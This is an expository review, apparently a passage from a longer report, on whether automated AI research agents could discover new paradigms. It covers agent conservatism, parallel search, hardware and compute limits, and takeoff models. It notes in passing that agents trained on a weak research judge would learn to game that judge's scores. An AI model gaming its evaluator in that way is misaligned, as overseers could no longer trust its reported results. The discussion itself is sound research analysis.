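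The sample is only two questions and five runs, and two of the runs were pilots with the model's reasoning turned off. In the fifth run, GPT-5.6 Sol worked on the TabPFN question with different agent software. It found more realistic data, but otherwise failed in much the same way and used up its $3,000 in just over two days. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, judgement or the ability to let go of an idea. They couldn't test Anthropic's Fable 5, because the company had limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. The agents also couldn't report failure without writing a paper, which may have pushed them towards negative results.

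### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

The strongest evidence against the hypothesis comes from research with fixed targets. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether agents could reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). Teams of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods, and tested each one on a small model with about 30 minutes of training. A method's score combined the shares of the possible improvement it achieved on several benchmarks, and was zero if it failed to improve on any one of them. Methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities didn't count.

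For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, in an average of 6.4 hours. Starting an agent team with a human idea didn't improve the results. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on larger models.

The researchers say this isn't a direct comparison. Each person submitted one idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have done well by luck. On three of the seven problems, no human idea that preserved the model's general abilities scored above zero, so the agents had little to beat. The participants also may not have been the strongest researchers in the field. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026)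 gives a reason not to extend the result to the rest of alignment research, much of which consists of fuzzy tasks where both people and agents could miss systematic errors.

The agents' methods were also highly conventional. On sycophancy, 98% of them trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on a published technique. On power seeking, 95% trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, another standard method. But on two problems, the agents switched to a different family of methods when it scored better.

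Chen and colleagues then tested the grader explanation almost directly. They ran agents whose proposals had to pass a language-model judge of novelty before going ahead. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power seeking, and performance on the benchmarks was as good or better. The human experts' ideas scored 36 and 41, so by this measure they were about as conventional as the unfiltered agents' ideas. In a separate test of behaviour in conversation, the more novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. A language model's opinion of novelty is weak evidence, for the reasons Gupta and Pruthi give, but the experiment shows that a different filter can change what agents produce.

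### Human conservatism and the effect of better training

Human researchers have career reasons to stay close to accepted work. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes science as an economy in which researchers compete for funding, laboratory access and talent, and work for reputation and credit for being first. A doctoral student can't easily spend three years on a project with a 5% chance of success. Unpopular fields also put researchers off because they have fewer colleagues, reviewers and jobs.

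An AI agent has no career to protect, so in this respect automated research could be bolder than human research. But human researchers are cautious for different reasons and to different degrees, and a few stubborn ones keep unpopular research programmes going, as happened with neural networks. Agents that share one model would tend to give up on the same ideas, which matters more when a laboratory runs many copies of it.

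The problems caused by training on checkable tasks seem the most likely to fade. Companies can train agents on longer projects and reward them for abandoning a bad approach or designing a fairer test. That training would need a reliable judge of research, and Kirgis and colleagues see some promise in the AI reviewers that kept rejecting the agents' drafts. But both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. In Si and colleagues' 2024 study, the best AI judge agreed with the experts only 53.3% of the time. Later models may well judge better, but an agent trained on a poor judge's scores would learn to produce whatever that judge rates highly.

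The influence of pretraining should weaken but probably won't disappear. Agents will learn more from their own experiments, including failures that people would never have published. Topic assignments and novelty filters already widen the range of their research. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, however, newer models were no better than older ones at arriving at human researchers' ideas, and running up to 17 times as many agents helped only a little. The models that matched human ideas most often were not the ones whose proposals reviewers liked best, so matching is an imperfect measure of progress.

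Better training alone won't remove the bias that comes from graders. A more capable grader could more often tell a sound but unfamiliar idea from a bad one. But even an excellent grader would have little evidence for a new approach that still performed worse than a tuned transformer. Work on that approach would continue only as long as the laboratory was willing to fund it despite poor results, as is also true of unusual research by humans.

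## Whether many parallel researchers would find what few cannot

Running many language models in parallel might compensate for their conservatism. If new paradigms come from rare ideas, a laboratory needs only one of its automated researchers to have the right idea and notice that it works. Few people can risk a career on a direction that will almost certainly fail, but a laboratory could assign a million agents to such directions and lose only computing time when nearly all of them failed.

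People neglected a good direction in chip design. A language model first reads a prompt, which takes a lot of calculation, and then writes its answer, which depends more on fast memory. Chips specialized for the two phases could process 1.8 to 2.5 times as much work, according to Sankaralingam (2026), in *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment*. Yet for years every major chip company sold one design for both. He blames incentives more than difficulty, since academics lacked data from real use and companies wanted to sell a single product. AI researchers that are cheap to run and have no careers to protect might find more opportunities like this.

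### The arithmetic of rare ideas

Let q be the chance that one project both tries the rare idea and recognizes its value. The chance that at least one of N independent projects succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − q)^N

If q, the chance that a single project succeeds, is one in a million, a million projects have a 63% chance of at least one success. But if the agents' shared training makes each of them a thousand times less likely to try the idea, q falls to one in a billion, and the same million projects have a 0.1% chance. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows the real value of q.

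It helps to split q into three parts:

q = p_try × p_build × p_notice

If one project in 1,000 tries the idea, 40% of those implement it correctly, and one in 400 of those recognizes the idea's value, then q is one in a million. Shared training mostly affects how many projects try the idea. Implementing it correctly depends on engineering skill, which has improved quickly in AI agents. Recognizing its value depends on how a laboratory tests ideas and how long it tolerates poor results.

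The formula also assumes that the projects are independent, but projects run by copies of one model are not. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the model's training has left it unable to find the idea, and a 10% chance that q is one in a million. A million copies then have a 6.3% chance of success, and adding more copies can never raise that above 10%. Models from different companies also tend to produce similar ideas, so mixing them would help only to the extent that they miss different ones.

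### DeepScientist's 21 successes

Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepScientist*, measured how often an automated system's ideas succeed. They gave the system three published methods to beat and more than 20,000 GPU-hours. A language model scored each new idea from 0 to 100 for its usefulness (v_u), its quality (v_q) and the value of exploring it (v_e). The system then tested the idea with the highest total:

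total = w_u·v_u + w_q·v_q + κ·v_e

The weights w_u and w_q favour ideas that look good already, while a larger κ favours uncertain ones.

| Task | Ideas | Tested | Beat the starting method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting AI-written text | 2,472 | 600 | 7 |
| Finding which agent caused a team's failure | 1,077 | 196 | 12 |
| Speeding up a language model's output | 1,330 | 312 | 2 |

Only 1.9% of the tested ideas succeeded. When the researchers skipped the scoring and tested 100 random ideas for each task, the success rate was effectively zero. Three hundred tests are too few to distinguish zero from half a percent, but the scoring seems to have helped. Experts who examined 300 failed trials found that about 60% had ended early because of implementation errors. Those trials are weak evidence about the ideas behind them, some of which may have been good.

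In a separate one-week experiment, the system had no successes with one or two GPUs, one success with four GPUs, four with eight, and eleven with sixteen. Weng and colleagues call this growth near-linear and suggest that it came partly from agents sharing their findings. The counts are too small to tell whether sharing helped or each GPU had about the same chance of success. Any improvement on the starting method also counted as a success, so the results don't show whether the system could produce a much deeper idea at all.

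The successes were not deep. The system devised instructions for a language model to find the cause of a failure by proposing a fix and predicting whether it would have worked. Accuracy rose from 12% to 29% on one set of cases and from 17% to 47% on another. The faster decoding method gained 1.9%. The best text detector treated writing as a signal and analysed it with wavelets, a standard tool of signal processing. It roughly halved detection time and raised a measure of accuracy from 0.800 to 0.863, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

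None of these methods changes how a neural network learns, so they are at depth 2 at most. Three human reviewers praised the originality of the system's papers but criticized missing comparisons and weak experiments. They gave the papers an average score of 5.00 out of 10, close to the 5.08 average for submissions to a leading AI conference.

Weng and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck has moved from having ideas to filtering and checking them. They consider this kind of search impractical for pretraining, where each test costs far more.

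### Dead ends and novelty search

An agent that always builds on its best result can get stuck, however many attempts it makes. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, compare this to a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when someone pulls their fingers apart. To get out, the person must first push their fingers together, which looks like a step backwards. They call a problem deceptive if following the score leads away from the solution. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* adds that a score usually gives less guidance as the goal becomes more ambitious.

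Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal and rewards behaviour that differs from earlier behaviour. The novelty of a candidate x is its average distance from the k most similar behaviours on record:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ_i dist(x, μ_i)

Here μ_i is the i-th most similar behaviour. In the main experiment, an evolutionary algorithm designed small neural networks to steer a robot through mazes with dead ends close to the exit. One version rewarded robots for finishing near the exit, and the other, novelty search, rewarded them for finishing where no robot had finished before. On the harder maze, rewarding closeness to the exit succeeded in 3 of 40 runs, random selection in 4, and novelty search in 39. A robot that left a dead end and took the long way round scored worse on distance to the exit, but novelty search kept it because it had reached a new place.

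The maze's walls mattered a lot, however. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the outer walls, robots could keep reaching new places by wandering off into empty space. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 of 100 for the search that rewarded closeness to the goal. The space of possible learning algorithms is more like the open maze, because there are endless ways for a program to be different and useless. Someone would also have to define a way to measure how differently two algorithms behave. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) calls this the hardest part of the method and proposes that people help guide the search.

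Quality-diversity methods are a compromise between searching for the best candidates and searching for varied ones. The best-known one, MAP-Elites, divides possible behaviours into a grid and keeps the best candidate in each cell, so a poor candidate can survive if the others in its cell are worse. Researchers disagree about how necessary this protection is. *Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) argues that a search can solve deceptive problems without explicitly maintaining diversity.

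Agents that do AI research have the problem these methods address, which is settling on an approach too soon. After seeing this in pilot runs, Kirgis and colleagues told their agents to spend a minimum amount of time exploring, but the agents still settled too soon. *FML-bench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 reached its best solutions sooner than Gemini 3.1 Pro but finished with worse ones when both ran the same agent software.

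*SwarmResearch* (Virk, Edds and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to AI engineering. A coordinating agent gives each research agent its own copy of the program, so an approach can survive without being the best so far. Some agents start without any record of earlier attempts, which makes them less likely to repeat the same approach. On one task, the system took about 11 hours to make a language model generate output 4.58 times as fast. An ordinary autoresearch loop, which keeps only improvements to a single program, reached 1.80 times in about 12 hours.

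The closest evidence for stepping stones in research on language models comes from *Auto-Research Arena* (2026), which gave agents nine efficiency goals and found that discoveries made for one goal could start a search for another. The coordinator still uses scores, so this isn't novelty search, and making an existing model run faster doesn't amount to a new way of learning.

### Duplicated work and work in sequence

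Extra agents add less than their number suggests if they repeat one another's work. Donaghy and Rastogi (2026), in *DEI*, tested this with Core War, a game in which small programs try to crash each other inside a simulated computer. Language models wrote the programs, and a search method called MAP-Elites kept the best one found for each cell in a grid of program traits. With the total number of model calls almost constant, a single search filled 63.0% of the grid, four parallel searches with the same model filled 59.0%, and four with different models filled 80.6%. At least in this game, dividing the work among copies of one model did not broaden the search.

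Letting agents read one another's results can prevent repetition but also encourage it. Virk and colleagues observe that agents with a shared memory tend to drop their own approaches and work on whichever approach is ahead. Assigning roles seems to help. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents that shared findings and had specialized roles produced GPU kernels with 1.9% to 27.5% lower latency than those of independent agents. They also beat agents that shared findings without specialized roles, by 1.3% to 33.9%.

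Some research can't run in parallel because one project needs the result of another. DeepScientist developed its final text detector by working on the limitations of its first successful one, and even a thousand agents could not have started that work before the first detector existed.

Virk and colleagues measured this trade-off by dividing 60 attempts in different ways, from 5 agents working for 12 rounds to 30 agents working for 2. A coordinator that decided after each result whether to extend it or start elsewhere beat the best fixed division on four of five tasks. The coordinator was a stronger model than the agents it directed, which may have helped, though it could only choose their starting points. A laboratory with a million agents would face the same choice, and we could infer little from its total number of attempts about how far it had taken any line of work.

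### What a game provides that research does not

Sankaralingam argues that AI systems are more likely than people to find paradigm shifts in computer architecture, rejecting the objection that automated search will get stuck improving familiar designs. His reason is that past shifts came from other fields, and a language model is trained on text from far more fields than any chip designer has studied. For example, processors that execute instructions out of order borrowed from the way compilers schedule them. He also points to AlphaZero, which found chess strategies that people had missed for centuries, and sees no reason in principle why automated search couldn't do the same for chips.

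The point about other fields is a good one. DeepScientist's use of wavelets is a small example, and the OpenAI model that disproved Erdős's conjecture used tools from a distant part of mathematics. But the comparison with chess is weak. The rules of chess determine exactly who has won, and a program can easily play millions of games against itself, so the final results show when a strange opening loses ground early but wins in the end. By contrast, a chip simulator only approximates the chip, and a small training run is only a rough guide to a large one.

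Sankaralingam accepts that simulations are imperfect and that the first choice of goal will be partly wrong. He would correct both with measurements from chips in use, but no such measurements exist for the first chips of a new kind. AlphaZero discovered new strategies within fixed rules, using a learning method that people had designed. A paradigm jump in AI would be more like replacing the learning method.

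Sankaralingam's own experiment doesn't settle whether many parallel researchers would find what few cannot. One language model extracted the problem from each of 95 recent chip-design papers, a second proposed five solutions without seeing the published one, and a third rated them. The third model rated 471 of 475 proposals viable and found that 232 matched the published mechanism. Elsewhere the paper describes 165 runs with different proportions. In both accounts, a language model rated viability, and human researchers had already found the problems. Sankaralingam concludes that formulating problems is the scarce skill, and concedes that reasoning about ordinary digital chips may not be enough to discover something as different as quantum computing.

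Mathematics is closer to a game because proofs can be checked reliably, so hundreds of failed ideas do little harm. In August 2026 Anthropic reported a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which the Riemann hypothesis places on a single line. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026), the best earlier proof showed that about 42% of the zeros lie on this line, and the new one raises this to more than 66%. To find the proof, an AI model generated over 600 initial ideas and coordinated about sixty other agents. A computer then checked the proof step by step.

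Gusev and Bernal Neira also ran their own groups of agents on optimization and physical science. Within weeks the agents produced so much output that the two researchers estimate a full review would take them months. Much of it appears incremental. The researchers have found no major error so far, but don't yet know how much is correct or new. A paradigm-changing idea could go unread in such a collection.

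### Ideas that start out worse

The hardest case is a good idea that at first performs worse than the method it could replace. Suppose a new way of learning needs three parts, and each project has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding any given part. If only the complete combination beats a transformer, a project has to find all three at once, and the chance of that, q, is one in a billion. If agents can recognize each part as progress, 15,000 projects, with 5,000 for each part, have a 98% chance of finding all three. Recognizing partial progress would therefore help more than having a thousand times as many researchers.

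Filtering by language models is especially likely to discard ideas that contradict what the models have learned about good design. In Sankaralingam's proposed system, language models would reject 9,500 of every 10,000 chip designs by argument alone, before any numerical test.

Even an excellent filter would leave many ideas to test. If one idea in a million can lead to a jump, and a filter keeps 90% of such ideas and 1% of the others, it would keep about 10,000 out of a million. DeepScientist's tests took roughly 20 GPU-hours each. At that rate, testing 10,000 ideas would take about 200,000 GPU-hours, which a large laboratory could provide.

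But those tests would identify the right idea only if it already worked well on a small scale. Otherwise it would look like the thousands of other ideas that failed the tests. The laboratory would have to keep developing many of them without knowing which one was right, and each round of larger experiments would cost more than the last.

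## Hardware, data and compute as gates on new paradigms

To keep developing an unproven idea, a laboratory needs computers that can run it well. Current AI chips do some calculations much faster than others, and this affects which ideas look promising. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) gave this effect its name. An idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals.

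### Neural networks before and after graphics processors

Hooker's main example is deep learning, for which most of the algorithms existed by 1989. Researchers had invented backpropagation more than once by then, and Yann LeCun and his colleagues had used it to train a convolutional network. But most of the field accepted deep networks only after AlexNet's success in 2012.

Hooker blames much of the delay on the central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip in nearly every computer of the time. A CPU is good at following complicated instructions one after another, but its data must pass through a single channel from memory. Each layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by a large matrix of weights, which takes a huge number of simple multiplications that could all happen at once. Deep networks had to move so much data through the memory channel that training them was impractical.

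Neural networks, like video games, need many simple calculations at once. In the 2000s, researchers began to train neural networks on the graphics processors (GPUs) developed for games. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

Hooker admits it is hard to know how an idea would have fared on different hardware. Neural networks in the 1990s also lacked convenient programming tools and a photo collection like ImageNet, so faster chips alone might not have been enough. Still, neural networks were a good idea that looked like a failure for decades, partly because of the machines people tested them on.

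### What ties present chips to matrix multiplication

Hooker reports that a new chip typically cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years to develop. It paid off only if people would use it for more than three years. Chip companies therefore design for calculations they expect to stay in demand. Matrix multiplication is the safest choice, because every company that runs neural networks needs it. Researchers then prefer methods that run fast on these chips, which gives the companies more reason to keep making them.

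Capsule networks show how existing hardware can hold back a new design. Their inventors wanted to fix a weakness of convolutional networks, which have trouble recognizing rotated objects. Capsule networks ran reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and Google's AI chips, because some of their steps don't reduce to large matrix multiplications. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises a similar concern about text diffusion, which refines a whole passage over several steps instead of writing it one token at a time. That example is weaker, since most text-diffusion models are themselves transformers.

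Even transformers use some operations that these chips handle less well, such as the exponentials that attention uses to turn scores into proportions. According to *Fast Polynomial Transcendentals for LLMs* (2026), matrix multiplication sped up so much more than exponentials on Nvidia's Blackwell chips that exponentials took up a substantial part of attention's running time. Nvidia then doubled the speed of exponentials in the next version, Blackwell Ultra. A chipmaker can therefore correct an imbalance quickly when it affects its main customers, but it would have little reason to do the same for an operation that only an unproven architecture needs.

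*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) suggests that researchers could influence hardware by writing algorithms for new kinds of chips before those chips are widely available, which would help create a market for them. Automated researchers could do a lot of this work, but they would need a reason to, and a laboratory that judges methods by their performance after five minutes on a GPU would reject most of these algorithms.

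### Gains that grow with scale

Even on hardware that suits it, a better method can also go unnoticed if most of its advantage appears only in large training runs. Until recently, estimates of progress mostly ignored this possibility. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 months). Over the period, this amounts to a compute-equivalent gain of about 22,000-fold.

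In their main model, Ho and colleagues treat progress as a steady function of time. Training compute also grew every year, so a method whose gain increased with compute would look like a series of new discoveries. They also tried versions in which different methods scale differently, and these fitted the data about as well as the main model.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the discoveries behind the 22,000-fold gain. They started with ablations, experiments that change one component at a time to measure its contribution. On a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, a better activation function gave a 1.17-fold gain, a better way of encoding word positions gave 1.44-fold, and replacing plain gradient descent with AdamW gave 1.67-fold. Moving the normalization step, which keeps the numbers in each layer within a stable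 range, gave 1.87-fold. Changing the learning-rate schedule made less than 5% difference.

Multiplying the separate estimates, including the one for switching from an LSTM to a transformer, predicted a 21.7-fold combined gain, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. The researchers suggest by analogy that a Model T engine might work even worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so a test that swaps only the engine exaggerates the newer engine's contribution.

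These results left most of the 22,000 unexplained. The researchers then trained transformers and LSTMs of different sizes and fitted a curve to each:

L − 1.9 = A · C^(−α)

L is the loss, C is the training compute, and 1.9 is the estimated loss that would remain however good the model was, since text is never fully predictable. The exponent α was 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs, so transformers improved faster as compute grew. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly poor loss, and 29 times as much to reach the best loss compared. Extending the curves to 2017 compute levels gives about a 77-fold gain.

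By contrast, a modern transformer and one without the main post-2017 improvements had nearly the same exponent. Those improvements gave about the same gain at every size tested.

Gundlach and colleagues identified one other scale-dependent improvement, a change in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan's team at OpenAI recommended using most additional compute for a larger model. DeepMind's Chinchilla study found in 2022 that the model and the amount of text should grow at the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that the two rules perform almost equally at 10^19 operations, but that the newer rule gives a 3.7-fold gain at 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the level they use for 2023 based on the trend among notable models.

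At that scale, their reconstruction of progress since the LSTM is

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,360

The first factor is the gain from replacing LSTMs with transformers trained by Kaplan's rule, the second is the gain from switching to the Chinchilla rule, and the third covers the scale-independent changes, including mixture of experts. Because gains multiply, the researchers compare their logarithms. The two scale-dependent changes account for log(1,309)/log(3,360), or 88%, of the reconstructed gain. At 10^16 operations, total progress over roughly the same period could be as little as 20-fold.

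This is a long extrapolation, because the largest scaling runs used tens of thousands of times less compute than the 1.3 × 10^22 operations to which the researchers extended the curves. The top models of 2023 used even more. The transformers in the scaling runs had at most 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 20.5 million, and the final experiments took three days on eight GPUs. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total could be between 485 and 35,860, though the two scale-dependent changes would still account for most of it. Researchers have also spent far less effort on scaling LSTMs than on scaling transformers, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap.

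Some evidence suggests that 88% is too low. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant gain of 2 for mixture of experts, based on earlier studies. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) cites one estimate of 7 at 10^22 operations and another of 20 at 10^20. These estimates differ too much to settle the size of the gain, but both exceed 2, and in both the gain keeps growing with compute.

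The two scale-dependent changes were at depth 1 and depth 3, so they are refinements. They matter for paradigm jumps because they show that a small test can badly underestimate a large improvement. The transformer led the LSTM even in the smallest runs, but Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method could do worse than its rival at small scale and better at large scale.

### A method that cheap tests would discard

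Consider an invented method whose compute-equivalent gain over a transformer is

f(C) = (1/3) · (C/10^17)^0.15

where C is the transformer's training compute.

| Training compute (operations) | Gain of the new method |
|---|---|
| 10^17 | 0.33 |
| 10^18 | 0.47 |
| 10^19 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 × 10^20 | 1.0 |
| 10^22 | 1.9 |
| 10^25 | 5.3 |

In a test at 10^17 operations, the new method needs three times as much compute as the transformer to reach the same loss. It breaks even near 1.5 × 10^20 operations, and at 10^25 it needs about a fifth as much compute as the transformer. A research agent that selects methods by their results in small-scale tests would discard it, and so would most people.

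Data filtering may be a real case of the opposite mistake, which is adopting a method because it helps in small experiments when it would hurt at scale. Forethought cites a paper which found that removing low-quality text helps when compute is scarce, but that using all the text is best when there is enough compute.

### Extrapolating from small runs

One reply is that a sensible laboratory would test the invented method at several sizes. Runs at 10^17, 10^18 and 10^19 operations would show the gain doubling from 0.33 to 0.67, and extending that trend would give a predicted gain above 5 at 10^25. The three runs take about 1.1 × 10^19 operations in total, so testing 10,000 ideas this way would take about 1% of the compute for one training run of 10^25 operations. An automated laboratory would have enough compute for that, even if it tried ten settings for each idea.

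The forecast would be imprecise, though. If the laboratory used only the smallest and largest runs and misjudged their gains by 20% in opposite directions, it could predict a gain at 10^25 as low as 1.5 or as high as 19. The method would still look worth pursuing, but the laboratory would struggle to rank it against thousands of others whose forecasts had similar errors.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) supports using small runs to study model design, provided that researchers check when their assumptions fail. It also explains how to divide a compute budget between runs of different sizes to minimize the effect of errors on the forecast. But it acknowledges that small runs are limited in how well they predict large-scale results when there is no reliable scaling law for the task. Even for pretraining loss, experts can get the extrapolation wrong, as Kaplan's team did. Later researchers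 traced that error partly to the small size of the team's models and partly to leaving some parameters out of the count.

Some methods show no trend at small scale. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers only works if the model sometimes answers correctly, because otherwise training has no successes to reward. Forethought suspects that it barely works below a certain model size, though nobody has measured this cleanly. If so, a laboratory that tested reasoning training only on tiny models would have found a flat line near zero. Small-scale tests of a new way of learning could give the same result.

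Testing at several sizes would therefore save many ideas that a single cheap test would discard, but not those that work only above a certain size. To test those properly, somebody would have to pay for a large run without encouraging results from small ones.

### Whether more researchers need more compute

A laboratory with a fixed number of chips might still make faster progress by employing more and better automated researchers, if careful thought could replace some of the experiments. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, research effort F depends on research compute K and labour L:

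F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ sets the relative importance of compute. Suppose γ is one half, and automation multiplies the number of researchers by 100 while compute stays the same. If σ is 2, research effort grows about 30-fold. If σ is 0.5, it doesn't quite double, and no number of additional researchers could more than double it.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data on wages, staff and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If laboratories use much more compute per employee when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, compute and employees are probably good substitutes. Their first model gave a σ of 2.58, which means researchers can replace compute quite easily.

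Their second model counts the experiments a laboratory could run at close to the size of its largest AI models. Compute became cheaper, but those AI models grew so fast that the cost of each such experiment rose faster than wages. With this second model, the estimate of σ was −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers would contribute nothing without extra experiments.

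We can't tell from the data which model is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This keeps the number of large experiments constant in the model that is supposed to measure its effect. The first result also depends on how they calculated the price of compute. When they used a different method, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below 1, the value that separates substitutes from complements.

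*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Whitfill and Wu, calls these findings inconclusive. It also cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. This is far from the assumed ratio, but the error would affect σ only if the ratio changed over the decade. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) agrees that the evidence is mixed, because nobody knows whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs.

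Tests of research agents suggest that compute isn't yet their main limitation. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports that giving an agent faster GPUs did not consistently improve its papers. Their average score from an automated reviewer fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26, which the paper attributes to poor experimental design. More reasoning may help. In *TasteVal* (2026), which tests research judgement, a version of Claude Opus 5 that spent more effort on reasoning used its experimental compute 1.38 times as efficiently, at 53% higher total cost. The confidence interval ran from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no benefit.

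Better reasoning probably saves more compute in refining the current paradigm than in searching for a new one. Researchers know a lot about how transformers behave, so experienced ones can predict the results of many experiments without running them. There are few earlier results to reason from for a method that works differently, so automated researchers might need more experiments to reach each useful conclusion, at least until they had learned how the method behaves.

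### Data for a system that learns by acting

Language models learned mostly from text that people had already written for other purposes. A paradigm in which a system learns by acting and observing the results would have no comparable collection to start from, because most of its data would not exist until the system acted. Records of another system's behaviour would help only partly, because a learner also needs to see what follows from its own mistakes.

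In a game or an accurate simulator, generating this data takes only computing time, as it did for AlphaZero. Software is similar. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* points out that agents can change an AI system, observe the result and quickly identify what speeds up their own progress. Collecting data in the physical world is much slower, since a robot can't practise pouring water faster than water falls. Genewein and colleagues note that automated researchers will still have to run experiments and collect data. How much extra compute helps with this depends on the field.

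How much data such a system needs may matter more than how quickly it can act. A 20-year-old has lived for about 175,000 hours. A thousand robots could record that many hours in just over a week. If their learning method needed a thousand times as much experience as a person does, they would take 20 years to record it. The comparison is rough, because a person's later experience builds on earlier learning, while a thousand robots that all start as beginners would mostly repeat the same first lessons.

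Cunningham and colleagues list a shortage of good data among the possible bottlenecks on self-improvement. They add that, according to Ho and colleagues, most algorithmic progress lets models get more out of the same data, which would ease the shortage. But this finding is about training on text and may not carry over to robots.

An automated laboratory would most easily discover a way of learning through interaction if it worked in software, where its agents could collect data quickly. The resulting system might be excellent at programming and AI research long before it could do useful physical work such as cooking.

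### Existing clusters, AI-designed chips and the brain

Alexander points out that AI companies already have the compute to scale up a new method quickly, which AlexNet's predecessors lacked. Forethought adds that growing compute makes scale-dependent methods easier to notice. If nobody had invented the transformer until 2026, even a badly built one might beat an LSTM by a factor of 100, so its inventors would hardly need good judgement to recognize it. Likewise, anyone could tell from a single run at 10^25 that the invented method above was better. But somebody would first have to give it that run, and existing clusters help only if the method suits their chips.

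Better chip design could loosen that restriction. In 2020, Hooker cited experiments that used reinforcement learning to arrange the components on a chip, and AlphaEvolve has since simplified a circuit in one of Google's chips. Agents that write kernels could also help unusual methods use current GPUs more efficiently. Field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose logic engineers can rearrange after manufacture, are another possibility. Hooker describes programming them as painful and slow, but coding agents could take over that work.

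AI could reduce the time needed to design a new chip, but companies would still have to manufacture it. Hooker cites an estimate of $7 billion for building a chip factory in 2017, and lead times of 10 to 20 years for hardware based on new materials. A company would also want evidence that a method works before making chips for it, but getting that evidence might require the chips. Automated research could help by simulating the new hardware or building a small, slow version of it.

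The human brain is the best evidence that a different paradigm might not need much compute or data. It has about 85 billion neurons, uses about as much power as an electric shaver, and learns from far fewer labelled examples than a typical neural network. It also seems to learn through local changes to its connections, whereas backpropagation sends an error signal through the whole network. If a similar algorithm ran well on one graphics card, as Byrnes expects, laboratories could test it cheaply without new chips.

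The brain's algorithm and hardware developed together, so the brain's low power consumption doesn't show that a GPU could run the same algorithm efficiently. A neuron stores and processes information in the same place, while a GPU constantly moves numbers to and from memory. If the brain's way of learning depends on this difference, an automated researcher could test the right algorithm on available chips and find that it performs worse than a transformer.

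## How models of AI takeoff represent paradigm change

Takeoff is the period in which AI systems go from roughly human ability at AI research to far beyond it. Economists and forecasters have built mathematical models of how long it might last. Most of these models don't represent new paradigms separately, because they combine all software progress into one number.

### Research effort and the acceleration condition

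That number is algorithmic efficiency (A), which Cunningham and colleagues define as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If researchers learn to train an equally good model with half the compute, A doubles. By one simple measure, the training needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, A rose about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

How fast A grows depends on how much research goes on and on how far A has already risen. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Alan Chan and colleagues write this as

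dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ shows how much extra researchers add: if λ is 1, twice as many researchers bring twice as much progress, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β shows how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A makes this easier to see:

growth rate of A = A^(−β) · E^λ

If β is 1, doubling A halves its growth rate unless research labour also grows.

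While people do the research, E can rise only as fast as companies hire. Under full automation, E rises with A, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more automated researchers or better ones. Chan and colleagues assume that E is proportional to A, so E = kA, and the growth rate becomes

growth rate of A = k^λ · A^(λ−β)

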